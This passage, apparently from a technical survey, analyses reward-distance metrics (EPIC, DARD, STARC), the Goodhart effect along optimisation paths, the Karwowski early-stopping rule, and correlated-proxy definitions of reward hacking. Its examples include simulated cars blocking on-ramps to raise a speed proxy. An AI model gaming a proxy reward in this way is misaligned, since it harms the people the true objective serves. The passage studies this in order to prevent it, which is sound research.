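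C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

DARD gets the next states from a model of the environment, where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ one that can follow s′. It then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC. Like EPIC, it removes shaping but not redistribution.

Some impossible transitions remain because R(S′, A, S″) evaluates a move from S′ to S″, but S″ is drawn as a successor of s′ and may not be reachable from S′. Drawing S″ as a successor of S′ instead would fix this, but the shaping terms would no longer cancel.

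Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. They trained one reward model by regression on reward values and another on comparisons between trajectories. With a random policy's transitions as the sample, they found:

| Task and reward model | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return after training |
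|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. Reacher is the fairer comparison because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately chose input features for Bouncing Balls that make a learned reward unreliable on impossible transitions. In Reacher, EPIC assigns the smaller distance to the much worse of the two reward models, while DARD ranks them correctly.

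DARD values are still hard to use as absolute measurements. A distance of 0.064 came with a loss of more than half the return in Reacher, while 0.110 came with no loss in Bouncing Balls. DARD also works poorly when nearby transitions have nearly the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps. Subtracting nearby rewards then removes most of the signal and leaves the noise.

Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues add that its canonicalisation can change a reward by more than shaping, so the canonicalised reward may not rank policies the same way as the original. DARD also still uses some impossible transitions, so it can give a positive distance between two rewards that agree on every possible transition.

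### Value-adjusted levelling from samples

STARC metrics remove redistribution as well as shaping, so they give the right result on the heads-or-tails example. Computing the projection means solving equations for the whole environment, but value-adjusted levelling, introduced earlier, requires only samples.

For each of the two rewards, the procedure of Skalse and colleagues is:

1. Choose a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and run it in the environment.
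2. Train a neural network to predict V(s), the discounted reward that this policy collects from state s onwards. After each step, move the prediction for s slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the prediction for the next state.
3. For a sample of states and actions, draw next states S′ from the environment and average R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over them.
4. Estimate the size of the result by averaging over the sample, and divide by it.

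The distance between the two normalised rewards is another average over sampled transitions. No step requires the transition probabilities, but the true reward must be available throughout.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects that learning V can take about as much work as learning a policy, which direct comparisons of rewards are supposed to avoid. Learning V for a fixed policy is easier than searching for the best policy, but the objection is reasonable for large environments. The paper also proposes a variant of EPIC for the common case where only a fixed dataset is available. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell encounters fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages then depend heavily on unrecorded rewards, so the variant adds further averages to compensate.

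### A test on 49,152 pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances track regret in 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards, moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps, and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons, from pairs of nearly identical rewards to pairs of unrelated ones.

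For each comparison, the researchers found the optimal policy for each reward and measured how much return it lost under the other reward, as a share of the range of returns. They defined regret as the average of the two losses and calculated its correlation with 223 distances, which combined different canonicalisations and norms (the count includes the measured regret itself). The L2 norm is the ordinary length of a vector, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The weighted L2 norm multiplies each squared entry by the probability of the transition.

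| Canonicalisation | L2 norm | Weighted L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Value-adjusted levelling beat the original versions of EPIC and DARD, which use the L2 norm. It also beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Part of its lead over the original EPIC comes from the norm. Weighting the norm by transition probabilities, with no other change, raises EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823, probably because impossible transitions no longer count.

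A distance that subtracts values but doesn't average over next states had the highest correlation overall, 0.876. It isn't a STARC metric because it lacks that averaging, though its weighted norm may have much of the same effect. Value-adjusted levelling was less sensitive than EPIC to the choice of norms. As long as the rewards were normalised, its correlation never fell below 0.707, while EPIC's fell as low as 0.052.

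The test supports value-adjusted levelling over its rivals, but it doesn't show that a designer could rely on the distance for a single proxy. Even a correlation of 0.873 leaves about a quarter of the variance in regret unexplained. The comparisons also cover a wide range of distances, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than among several serious candidates that are all close to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues left out the projection because it would have taken too much computation at this scale, so there is no figure for the projected angle.

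### When equivalent rewards appear 53 degrees apart

In the random environments, Skalse and colleagues knew every transition probability and reward. They also tried value-adjusted levelling in Reacher, which has an 11-dimensional continuous state and a 2-dimensional continuous action. There they estimated V with a neural network and everything else by sampling, then measured how far four rewards were from the true one. The distance they used here is the full Euclidean distance between normalised rewards, which equals 2 sin(θ/2) and ranges from 0 to 2.

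| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Corresponding angle | Correct angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.897 | 53° | 0° |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.257 | 78° | unknown |
| Random reward | 1.378 | 87° | about 90° |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.706 | 117° | 180° |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are far off. Two equivalent rewards should be at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.897. This corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, but would correspond to 127 degrees under the halved distance of Skalse and Abate.

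Skalse and colleagues think the overestimate likely arises because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the reversed reward was too low. Independent errors in the two canonicalised rewards would explain both results, since they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and so pull the estimated angle towards 90 degrees. The learned values are a plausible source of these errors. If the network's prediction is off by e(s), the canonicalised reward contains an extra γe(S′) − e(s), which is the kind of shaping the method is supposed to remove.

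A shared error of this kind may do little harm when ranking candidate rewards, but it matters much more when the angle itself is an input. If a perfect proxy is measured at an angle of 53 degrees, the sine bound allows a loss of up to 80% of ‖MR₀‖ · D. A rule that stops optimisation earlier for larger angles, such as the one Karwowski and colleagues propose, would then reduce true return unnecessarily.

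Underestimating the angle is more dangerous, because the rule would let optimisation continue past the point where its guarantee ends. This could happen with a reward like Mirage if the sample misses the places where the reward is wrong. Comparing the true reward with a shaped copy of itself, as in the Reacher test, is a useful check for noise because the correct distance is known to be zero. The test can't reveal gaps in the sample's coverage, because the two rewards are equivalent everywhere.

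### Few estimates for large reward models

Researchers have published few such distances for large learned reward models. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC as the available metrics and describes them as particularly suitable for datasets that contain the true rewards. The estimates from 2025 and 2026 therefore come mostly from simulated control and robotics tasks.

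One of the closest examples is *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their reward model scores how well an image matches a written goal and, at 86 million parameters, is small compared with the reward models used for language models. They first trained it on the true reward until it could partly solve each task, then fine-tuned it without the true reward, for example by teaching it that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning equally far right. Across four tasks, the EPIC distance fell from 0.30–0.43 before fine-tuning (angles of 34–51 degrees) to 0.23–0.31 after it (27–36 degrees).

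*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports EPIC distances of 0.47 to 0.54 for its reward model on four simulated robot tasks. The three rival methods ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, where 0.71 means no correlation. The sample came from a policy trained on expert demonstrations, so it has the same weakness as the expert's sample in the Mirage test.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a larger study, casts doubt on whether such distances predict how well trained robots perform. In the study, the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote reward functions for robots as code and revised them after seeing how the trained robots behaved. On ten manipulation tasks, most methods produced rewards with an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the correlation between this distance and the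 trained robots' scores was only −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks. Repeated revision improved the robots' performance but did not, on average, bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's.

This result is weaker evidence against EPIC than it looks. The sample contained only 1,024 transitions, all from competent policies, so it could miss errors that matter on other transitions. The score also depends on how easy a reward is to learn from, which EPIC and similar distances don't measure. A reward given only for success can be exactly right and still train a robot poorly, because a robot that almost never succeeds by chance rarely receives it.

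*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates its learned rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from the previous section rather than a distance, because training policies in its environments would take too many resources.

For a language model that gives a single response to each prompt, the calculation would be fairly simple. There are no later states, so canonicalisation only requires subtracting the average reward of a sample of responses to the same prompt. It is harder to obtain a true reward for comparison and a sample that includes the kinds of responses optimisation will later produce.

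## The point at which true reward starts to fall

Worst-case regret covers every policy change that the proxy permits, including many that no training run would make. An actual run follows one path from the reference policy towards the proxy's optimum, and the true return may peak somewhere along it. To locate the peak, we need a model of the path as well as the angle. Karwowski and colleagues model the path as steepest ascent through the occupancy polytope and assume that the designer has an upper bound θ on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward.

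### How the path bends

Steepest ascent always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the projected proxy. Moving a distance s changes the true return by

s · cos θ · ‖MR₀‖

where θ is the actual angle and MR₀ the projected true reward. The change is positive whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, so on this path any such proxy does some good at first.

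Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action in some state has reached zero and can't go lower. The path then loses the part of its direction that points out through the face and continues along the face. This repeats at each new face until no available direction raises the proxy return, so the path is a chain of straight segments. True return starts to fall when a bend leaves the path's direction more than 90 degrees from the true reward.

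In the running example, the path starts at the centre of the rectangle, where the policy chooses at random and the true return is 0.500. Optimising proxy P first raises q, the probability of action 1 in situation B, and very slightly lowers p, the probability of action 1 in situation A. The path reaches the long side of the rectangle, q = 1, when p is 0.494 and the true return is 0.545. From then on only p can change. P rewards action 2 slightly more than action 1 in A, so the path follows this side to p = 0, and the true return falls to 0.100. The proxy return rises throughout, from 0.005 at the centre to 0.056 where the path meets the side and 0.100 at the end.

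Under proxy Q, the path hits the face p = 1 first, with q at 0.05 and a true return of 0.905. It then follows the short side to q = 0, which lowers the true return to 0.900. Both proxies lie 50.7 degrees from the true reward and produce a Goodhart effect, but the true return drops by 0.445 under P and by 0.005 under Q.

The path bends more sharply the more squarely it hits the face. Let β be the angle between the projected proxy and the direction pointing straight out of the face. After a bend at a single face, the path makes an angle of 90° − β with the proxy, so a true reward at an angle θ from the proxy can fall only if θ is larger than β. For P and Q, β is 5.7°, so the path turns almost at a right angle.

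A sharp bend does not always lower the true return. The path for the proxy with advantages (0.1, 1) also hits the face q = 1 at 5.7 degrees, but this proxy rewards action 1 more in situation A, so the path turns the other way along the long side and the true return rises all the way to 1.0.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle between the path and the proxy never shrinks from one segment to the next. If it did, the later segment would climb more steeply than the earlier one, and so would the straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one. That line lies inside the polytope because the polytope is convex, so steepest ascent would have taken it instead of the earlier segment.

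From this they conclude that true return becomes more likely to fall as optimisation pressure grows. This describes a tendency, and a particular run can go against it. Take three equally likely situations with two actions each. The polytope is now a cube, and we can measure positions from its centre in units of half a side, so that each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. A proxy pointing in the direction (0.768, 0.5, 0.4) produces this path:

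| Point on the path | Position |
|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) |
| First bend | (1, 0.651, 0.521) |
| Second bend | (1, 1, 0.8) |
| Proxy's optimum | (1, 1, 1) |

True return can partly recover after it has started to fall. For example, if the true reward points in the direction (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), about 55 degrees from the proxy, the gain in true return is 0.744 at the first bend, 0.66 at the second and 0.70 at the end. The middle segment mostly changes behaviour in the second situation, where the proxy is wrong, and the last segment changes behaviour only in the third, where the proxy is right.

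### A stopping rule that needs only the proxy

A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell whether a bend in the optimization path turns toward it or away from it. But a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward limits what the true reward can be, and Karwowski and colleagues use this to check whether each step could lower the true reward before taking it.

Let d be the step, meaning the next policy's occupancy measure minus the current one's, and let ψ be the angle between d and the projected proxy. Their theorem is that some reward within θ of the proxy falls on this step exactly when

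cos ψ < sin θ

The proof needs only a few lines:

1. A reward's return falls on the step exactly when its projected vector makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with d.
2. A reward within θ of the proxy makes an angle of at most ψ + θ with d. Rotating the proxy by θ directly away from d produces a reward that reaches this limit. (If ψ + θ exceeds 180 degrees, the exact opposite of d is among the allowed rewards.)
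3. Some allowed reward therefore falls exactly when ψ + θ is more than 90 degrees, or ψ > 90° − θ. Because the cosine shrinks as an angle grows, this is the same as cos ψ < cos(90° − θ), and cos(90° − θ) equals sin θ.

The cosine of ψ is the gain in proxy return divided by the length of the step and of the projected proxy, so we can also write the test as

[J₁(next policy) − J₁(current policy)] / ‖d‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

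where J₁ is the proxy return and MR₁ the projected proxy. The left-hand side is the slope of the climb. The rule is to stop as soon as the slope of the next step is below the threshold on the right. Nothing in it refers to the true reward except θ.

For P, θ is 50.7 degrees, so sin θ is 0.774. The first segment runs parallel to the proxy, so its cosine is 1, which is above sin θ, and optimization continues. The second segment's cosine is 0.10, which is below sin θ, so the rule stops optimization at the bend, with a true return of 0.545 instead of 0.100. For Q, the rule also stops optimization at the bend, with a true return of 0.905.

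In this example, the bound θ doesn't have to be accurate, because any value from just above 5.7 degrees up to 90 degrees makes the rule stop both proxies at the same points. But if a designer thought P was within 5 degrees of the true reward, the threshold would be 0.087, and the rule would let the run continue to 0.100. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

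The paper states the theorem for angles θ up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. Beyond 90 degrees, sin θ shrinks while the set of allowed rewards keeps growing. At 180 degrees the threshold is zero, so the rule would allow every step that raises the proxy return, even though the true reward could be the exact opposite of the proxy. For any θ above 90 degrees, every possible step lowers the return under at least one allowed reward.

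The pseudocode also has its inequality reversed, both in Karwowski and colleagues' October 2023 preprint and in the version published at ICLR 2024. It continues while the slope is at or below the threshold, so anyone who followed it literally would reject the safe steps and take the risky ones. The theorem and the surrounding text have the correct direction.

The same line of pseudocode uses the length of the full reward vector instead of the projected one, which makes the threshold too high. The proxy (1, 0, 1, 0), which is identical to the true reward in the running example, has a full length of 1.41 and a projected length of 1. With θ at 50.7 degrees, the full length gives a threshold of 1.09. No step can have a slope above 1, so the rule would not allow any optimisation.

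### Whether the rule stops at the best point

No step before the stopping point lowers the return of any allowed reward, so the smallest of these returns, which is the return the designer is guaranteed, does not fall either. Karwowski and colleagues claim in a corollary that if the slope decreases along the path, as it does under steepest ascent, the stopping point has the highest guaranteed return of any point on the path.

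The cube is a counterexample. Suppose θ is 30 degrees, which makes the threshold 0.5, and the possible true rewards are all those of projected length 1 within 30 degrees of the proxy (0.768, 0.5, 0.4). The three segments have cosines of 1, 0.64 and 0.4, so the rule stops before the last one, at (1, 1, 0.8).

To find the guaranteed gain at any point, let D₁ be the distance moved along the proxy and D₂ the distance moved at right angles to it. The worst allowed reward is the proxy rotated by θ away from the total displacement, and it gains

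cos θ · D₁ − sin θ · D₂

At the stopping point, D₁ is 1.588 and D₂ is 0.343, so the guaranteed gain is 1.204 in units of half a side. At the proxy's optimum, D₁ is 1.668 and D₂ is 0.466, so the guaranteed gain is 1.212 in the same units. Continuing to the optimum would therefore have been slightly better in the worst case.

The corollary fails because the reward that falls on the last segment is not the one with the smallest total gain:

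| Allowed true reward | Gain at the stopping point | Gain at the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.833, 0.542, −0.112), which falls fastest on the last segment | 1.285 | 1.263 |
| (0.985, 0.133, 0.106), which has the smallest gain at the stopping point | 1.204 | 1.224 |

The reward in the upper row falls slightly on the last segment, but it rose so much earlier that it still ends above the worst case. The reward in the lower row determines the guarantee at the stopping point, and it would rise if optimization continued.

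This can't happen in two dimensions, because the path always bends to the same side, so the same reward is the worst for every bend and for the whole displacement. The corollary therefore holds in the running example. In more dimensions, the rule can stop before the guaranteed return peaks, but never after it.

The corollary is only for finding the best point on one path. Karwowski and colleagues also describe an objective for choosing the best policy against all rewards within the angle, without restricting the search to that path.

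### How much true return the stop leaves behind

Karwowski and colleagues also offer a bound on the regret of the policy that steepest ascent has reached. If both rewards have length 1, θ is the angle between them and d is now the total displacement from the start, the bound is

regret ≤ D − ‖d‖ · cos θ

where D is the diameter of the polytope. Their argument is that the best policy can't be more than D better than the starting policy, and that optimisation has already gained ‖d‖ · cos θ. While the path runs parallel to the proxy, this is correct. Once it has bent, the displacement no longer points along the proxy, and the gain can be much smaller or even negative.

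Proxy P is a counterexample, since its rectangle is long and thin. We take both rewards in projected form and rescale P to length 1, which changes neither the path nor the true return. The diameter is 1.281. Full optimisation ends at a corner, half a diagonal or 0.640 from the centre. With a cosine of 0.633, the bound is

1.281 − 0.640 × 0.633 = 0.875

but the actual regret is 0.9.

To repair the bound, let φ be the angle between the total displacement and the projected proxy. The displacement can then make an angle of up to θ + φ with the true reward, so the correct version is

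regret ≤ D − ‖d‖ · cos(θ + φ)

as long as θ + φ is at most 180 degrees. (For larger sums, the cosine is replaced by −1.) Up to the first bend, φ is zero and the two versions agree. At P's optimum, φ is 78 degrees and the cosine of θ + φ is −0.62, so the corrected bound is 1.68. This is true but uninformative, because the whole range of true return in the example is only 1.0.

The bound isn't much help at the stopping point either. P has moved only 0.071 from the centre when it reaches the bend, so the bound is 1.24, while the actual regret is 0.455. The diameter dominates the bound whenever the rule stops early, which is when a designer would most want to know how much return is lost by stopping.

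The test for a single step is the one result of the three that holds, provided θ is at most 90 degrees. Until the stopping point, no step lowers the return under any reward within θ of the proxy, so the true return is at least as high as it was at the start. The other two results were meant to show that stopping there loses little, but neither shows this in general.

### Stopping early in simulated environments

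The experiments by Karwowski and colleagues give an idea of the typical cost. Their 30,400 runs, 19.3% of which showed a Goodhart effect, covered several kinds of small environment:

- In Gridworld, an agent moves around a square grid with sides of 2 to 14 cells. It either receives random rewards or, in the version called Path, has a penalty-free route to the goal.
- Cliff is a grid with a dangerous bottom row. An agent next to the edge falls off with probability 0.5 on each move.
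- RandomMDP has 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and random transition probabilities.
- TreeMDP is a branching tree in which half of the endpoints lead back to the root.

They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and set between 10% and 90% of the reward values to zero. Because they constructed the rewards themselves, they knew the exact angle in every run and could give it to the stopping rule.

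Exact steepest ascent required too much computation at this scale, so the researchers trained policies at a series of optimisation pressures and treated the results as successive points on the path. They used two methods. One adds a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy reward, as described earlier. The other makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best proxy return achievable after that action and α again controls the pressure.

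With the stopping rule, the Goodhart effect disappeared in every case. But the rule also gave up a lot of true reward, between 10% and 44% on average depending on the environment. These are the results for training with the randomness bonus:

| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |
| TreeMDP | 20% | 10% | 49% |
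| Gridworld | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |

The other training method gave very similar averages. In every environment, the worst runs lost nearly all of the true reward. The typical RandomMDP run lost almost nothing, so its average loss comes from a minority of runs with large losses. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

The rule should be most valuable when the Goodhart effect would otherwise be large. Among runs with some drop, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relationship between the size of the drop and the loss from stopping early. In fractions of the normalised return, the line is

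loss = 0.388 − 1.863 × drop

The line reaches zero at a drop of 0.21, so on average, stopping early increased the true reward only if full optimisation would have lowered it by more than about a fifth of the achievable range. Such drops were uncommon, since the number of runs fell roughly exponentially with the size of the drop. The line explains only 23% of the variation, so it predicts the result of a single run poorly.

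These averages give each lost unit of reward the same weight, whether it comes from missed improvement or active harm. A designer who fears a severe failure may be willing to give up 40% of the reward to rule it out. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding the Goodhart effect is essential.

### What predicts the drop and its onset

In further experiments, Karwowski and colleagues changed one property of the environment at a time. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward was larger, the true reward tended to fall further (correlation 0.29) and to start falling earlier (correlation −0.34). Both correlations are in the direction the geometry suggests, but they are weak. The angle accounts for about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop and 12% of the variation in its onset.

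Comparing P and Q suggests why. When pressure is measured by the randomness bonus, on a scale from 0 to 1, the true return peaks at a pressure of 0.22 under P and 0.85 under Q. The two proxies have the same length and angle, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the polytope and the direction of the error.

Most other properties had little influence. The number of states had no statistically significant effect, and Karwowski and colleagues saw no effect from how predictable the transitions were. Agents that cared more about distant rewards had slightly larger drops, with a correlation of 0.07. The researchers call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation is only −0.06, and with so many runs even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

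### The cost of allowing for every reward

The rule protects against every true reward within the angle, so it can be very cautious when the proxy is better than the designer believes. Suppose the proxy in the running example is perfect, with advantages (1, 1), but the designer knows only that it lies within 50.7 degrees of the true reward. The path rises diagonally from the centre and hits the face q = 1 at p = 0.556, where the true return is 0.6. The next segment would raise p to 1 and the true return to 1.0, but the rule stops before it because the segment's cosine is 0.707, below the threshold of 0.774.

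Stopping there is reasonable given the information available. The vector (−0.1, 1) is also within 50.7 degrees of the proxy, and if it were the true reward, the next segment would lower the true return from 0.05 to 0.01. The rule can't distinguish this vector from the actual true reward. With a bound of 45 degrees or less, the rule would have allowed the whole path.

In one-step tasks with two actions per situation, the policy becomes deterministic in one more situation each time the path hits a face. The squared cosine of the next segment is the share of the proxy's squared projected length that belongs to the remaining situations. The rule stops once this share is below sin² θ, which is 25% for an angle of 30 degrees and 60% for 50.7 degrees.

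Steepest ascent also settles the policy in rare situations first, because a rare situation corresponds to a short side of the polytope and the path reaches the end of a short side sooner. The path for the perfect proxy therefore settles the policy in situation B, which comes up 10% of the time, and stops before it has changed the policy much in situation A.

The policy may therefore still behave quite randomly when the rule stops. At that point, the policy trained on the perfect proxy takes action 1 in situation A only 55.6% of the time, and the one trained on P does so 49.4% of the time. The guarantee concerns the average return, so individual runs can still go badly. Where unpredictable behaviour is itself dangerous, the rule would need to be combined with other safeguards.

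When Karwowski and colleagues presented the paper in a forum post in October 2023, a reader suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. The reader gave the example of an agent that plays Super Mario and earns a point for every unit it moves to the right. An agent that presses buttons at random stays near the start and never reaches a pit. As it learns to go right, it falls into pits more often, and it learns to jump over them only with further training. A reward for falling into pits would therefore rise at first and then fall. If the rule also had to keep that reward from falling, it would have to stop training before Mario cleared the first obstacle.

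The reply in the discussion was that the rule only has to protect rewards within θ of the proxy, not every reward that rises at first. A reward for falling into pits conflicts with moving right and may well be more than θ from the proxy. The example also describes gradual changes to a policy, while steepest ascent in the polytope already accounts for where each action leads, so it needn't pass through a phase of falling into pits.

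This answers the example but only part of the concern. It relies on a small θ. A designer who can justify only a large θ has to protect many rewards that are probably irrelevant. The losses of 10% to 44% also occurred even though the rule was given the exact angle.

### Refining the proxy instead of stopping

Karwowski and colleagues propose a way to continue past the stopping point when the designer can evaluate the true reward, but only with great effort. Whenever the next step would lower some reward that the current angle bound allows, the designer obtains a more accurate proxy and a smaller bound, then continues. The designer therefore needs to evaluate the true reward only when the remaining uncertainty could affect the next step.

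The paper states that this procedure ends at the policy that is best under the true reward, but the proof does not cover one case. The procedure ends when no step can raise the return of the current proxy, and the proxy may still be too inaccurate at that point to identify the true optimum.

Suppose the current proxy in the running example has advantages (1, 0.4) and the bound is 30 degrees. The path hits the face q = 1, continues along it with a cosine of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.5, and ends with action 1 in both situations. No step triggers a request. But the true advantages could be (1, −0.1), which are 27.5 degrees from the proxy's and so within the bound. Action 2 would then be better in situation B, and the final policy would earn 0.89 instead of 0.90.

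The remedy is to also keep refining the proxy at the end of the path, until the same corner is optimal for every reward within the angle. With that addition, the idea is probably the most practical use of the rule, because it uses further evaluations to avoid losing reward. It still requires a reliable bound on the angle after every refinement.

### Training that takes a different path

Another objection is that real training, particularly of language models, doesn't follow steepest ascent through the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to follow it roughly, because steepest ascent resembles gradient-based methods. But those methods follow the gradient with respect to a policy's parameters, and the same change in parameters can move the occupancy measure by very different amounts.

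Natural policy gradients are a common alternative. They measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities of actions, regardless of how the policy is parameterised. In *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024) describe the widely used training algorithms PPO and TRPO as versions of this method, and mention the development of ChatGPT among its uses.

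They analyse a less common variant that measures changes in the whole occupancy measure. If the policy class is rich enough, the point it reaches at time t is the one that maximises

return − (1/t) · (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting point)

over the polytope. The penalty weakens as training continues, so the path approaches the optimum. But it stays strictly inside the polytope at every finite time. It never hits a face, and it curves gradually instead of bending.

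For a one-step task that starts from random choice, this path is easy to calculate. The probability of action 1 in each situation is 1/(1 + e^(−ta)), where a is the proxy's advantage for action 1. The usual natural policy gradient and training with a randomness bonus give the same path in this case. We can also calculate the path of the ordinary policy gradient, which adjusts a score for each action and changes behaviour fastest in common situations. For the running example, the paths have these true returns:

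| Path | Peak under P | Peak under Q | Stopping point for a perfect proxy, θ = 50.7° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest ascent through the polytope | 0.545 | 0.905 | 0.6 |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.501 | 0.933 | none (approaches 1.0) |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0.500 (at the start) | 0.934 | 0.5 (at the start) |

All three paths lead to the same optimum, with a true return of 0.1 under P and 0.9 under Q, but they differ considerably along the way. Under P, the ordinary policy gradient lowers the true return from the first step, although the angle is well below 90 degrees, because it changes behaviour in the common situation A almost as fast as in B, and A matters nine times as much. The initial rise therefore depends on steepest ascent, not on the angle alone.

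The natural policy gradient shows that the faces aren't essential to the Goodhart effect either. Along its path under P, the true return peaks at 0.501 and starts to fall while both probabilities are still far from 0 and 1, so the path is not yet near a face. The limits on the probabilities still matter, because B changes more slowly as q approaches 1.

The losses measured in the experiments may also differ from those of the algorithm in the theory, because the experiments used policies from training with a randomness bonus and from the similar e^(Q/α) formula. In the running example, both methods follow the natural policy gradient's path. With a perfect proxy and a bound of 50.7 degrees, the rule never stops on that path, because the cosine stays at 0.781, just above the threshold. Under steepest ascent, the same rule loses 0.4 in reward.

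Karwowski and colleagues reply that if an algorithm's slope doesn't steadily decrease, the only harm is that the rule may stop at a worse point, and the rule still prevents the Goodhart effect. They are right, because the test compares two policies regardless of how training got from one to the other. Under P, the test rejects the ordinary policy gradient's first step, which would have lowered the true return. But it also rejects the first step under the perfect proxy, so the designer gains nothing from having a perfect proxy.

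The test is even harder to apply to a language model because it needs the length of each step in occupancy space, which has one axis for every combination of prompt and response. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures from samples of behaviour, but note that this can take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Updates based on small batches also move the policy in directions unrelated to the proxy. This lengthens the step without raising the proxy return, which lowers the cosine, so the rule would probably stop training almost immediately.

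Even in a small environment, the guarantee is only as good as the bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A proxy that looks accurate on familiar behaviour may still be far from the true reward.

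## Guarantees when agreement is known only on a reference policy's behaviour

In the forum discussion of the paper by Karwowski and colleagues, another reader objected that Goodhart effects are failures of generalisation, not of approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every possible outcome, fully optimising it loses at most 2ε, so small inaccuracies alone do little harm. In one often-told example of a Goodhart effect, the British offered a reward for dead snakes, and people responded by farming snakes. In another, Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they produced made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Both proxies matched the goal under familiar conditions and stopped matching it once people had a reason to behave differently. The reader worried that bounding the angle between the rewards assumes this kind of failure doesn't happen.

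One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives every state-action pair equal weight, whereas people judge a proxy on the behaviour they happen to see. Two rewards can agree closely on that behaviour and still be far apart in angle. The author added that the results are therefore useful mainly for methods that can estimate the distance between the two rewards during training.

The reply shows that the theorems do cover unfamiliar behaviour, but a designer who has checked a proxy only on familiar behaviour still doesn't know the angle. Equal weighting also has a weakness, because each combination counts for very little. In the earlier example with 10,000 actions, an error about a single action barely changed the angle but caused a total loss.

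### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from what a designer can check. They take a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and draw states and actions as often as that policy encounters them. Over these draws, they compute the correlation between the proxy R₁ and the true reward R₀:

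r = E_ref[ (R₁ − m₁)/σ₁ · (R₀ − m₀)/σ₀ ]

Under the reference policy, the two rewards have means m₁ and m₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. The definition only requires r to be positive. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches.

The reference policy also provides a threshold for failure. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is much narrower than the definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, under which almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. If the reference policy in the running example chooses at random, fully optimising proxy P counts as reward hacking, but fully optimising proxy Q doesn't, even though the true return falls slightly near the end.

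To test the definition, Laidlaw and colleagues used five tasks:

- **Traffic:** a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population. The proxy leaves out the political cost of the measures.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The true reward measures their health, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
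- **Language model:** a small reward model is the proxy for a larger, more robust one.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants on a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.

In every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint pushed the true return below the reference policy's. In the traffic task, the automated cars learned to block the motorway on-ramps. This raised the average speed because traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for long, so the correlation under human driving provided almost no information about this behaviour.

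### A lower bound on the true improvement

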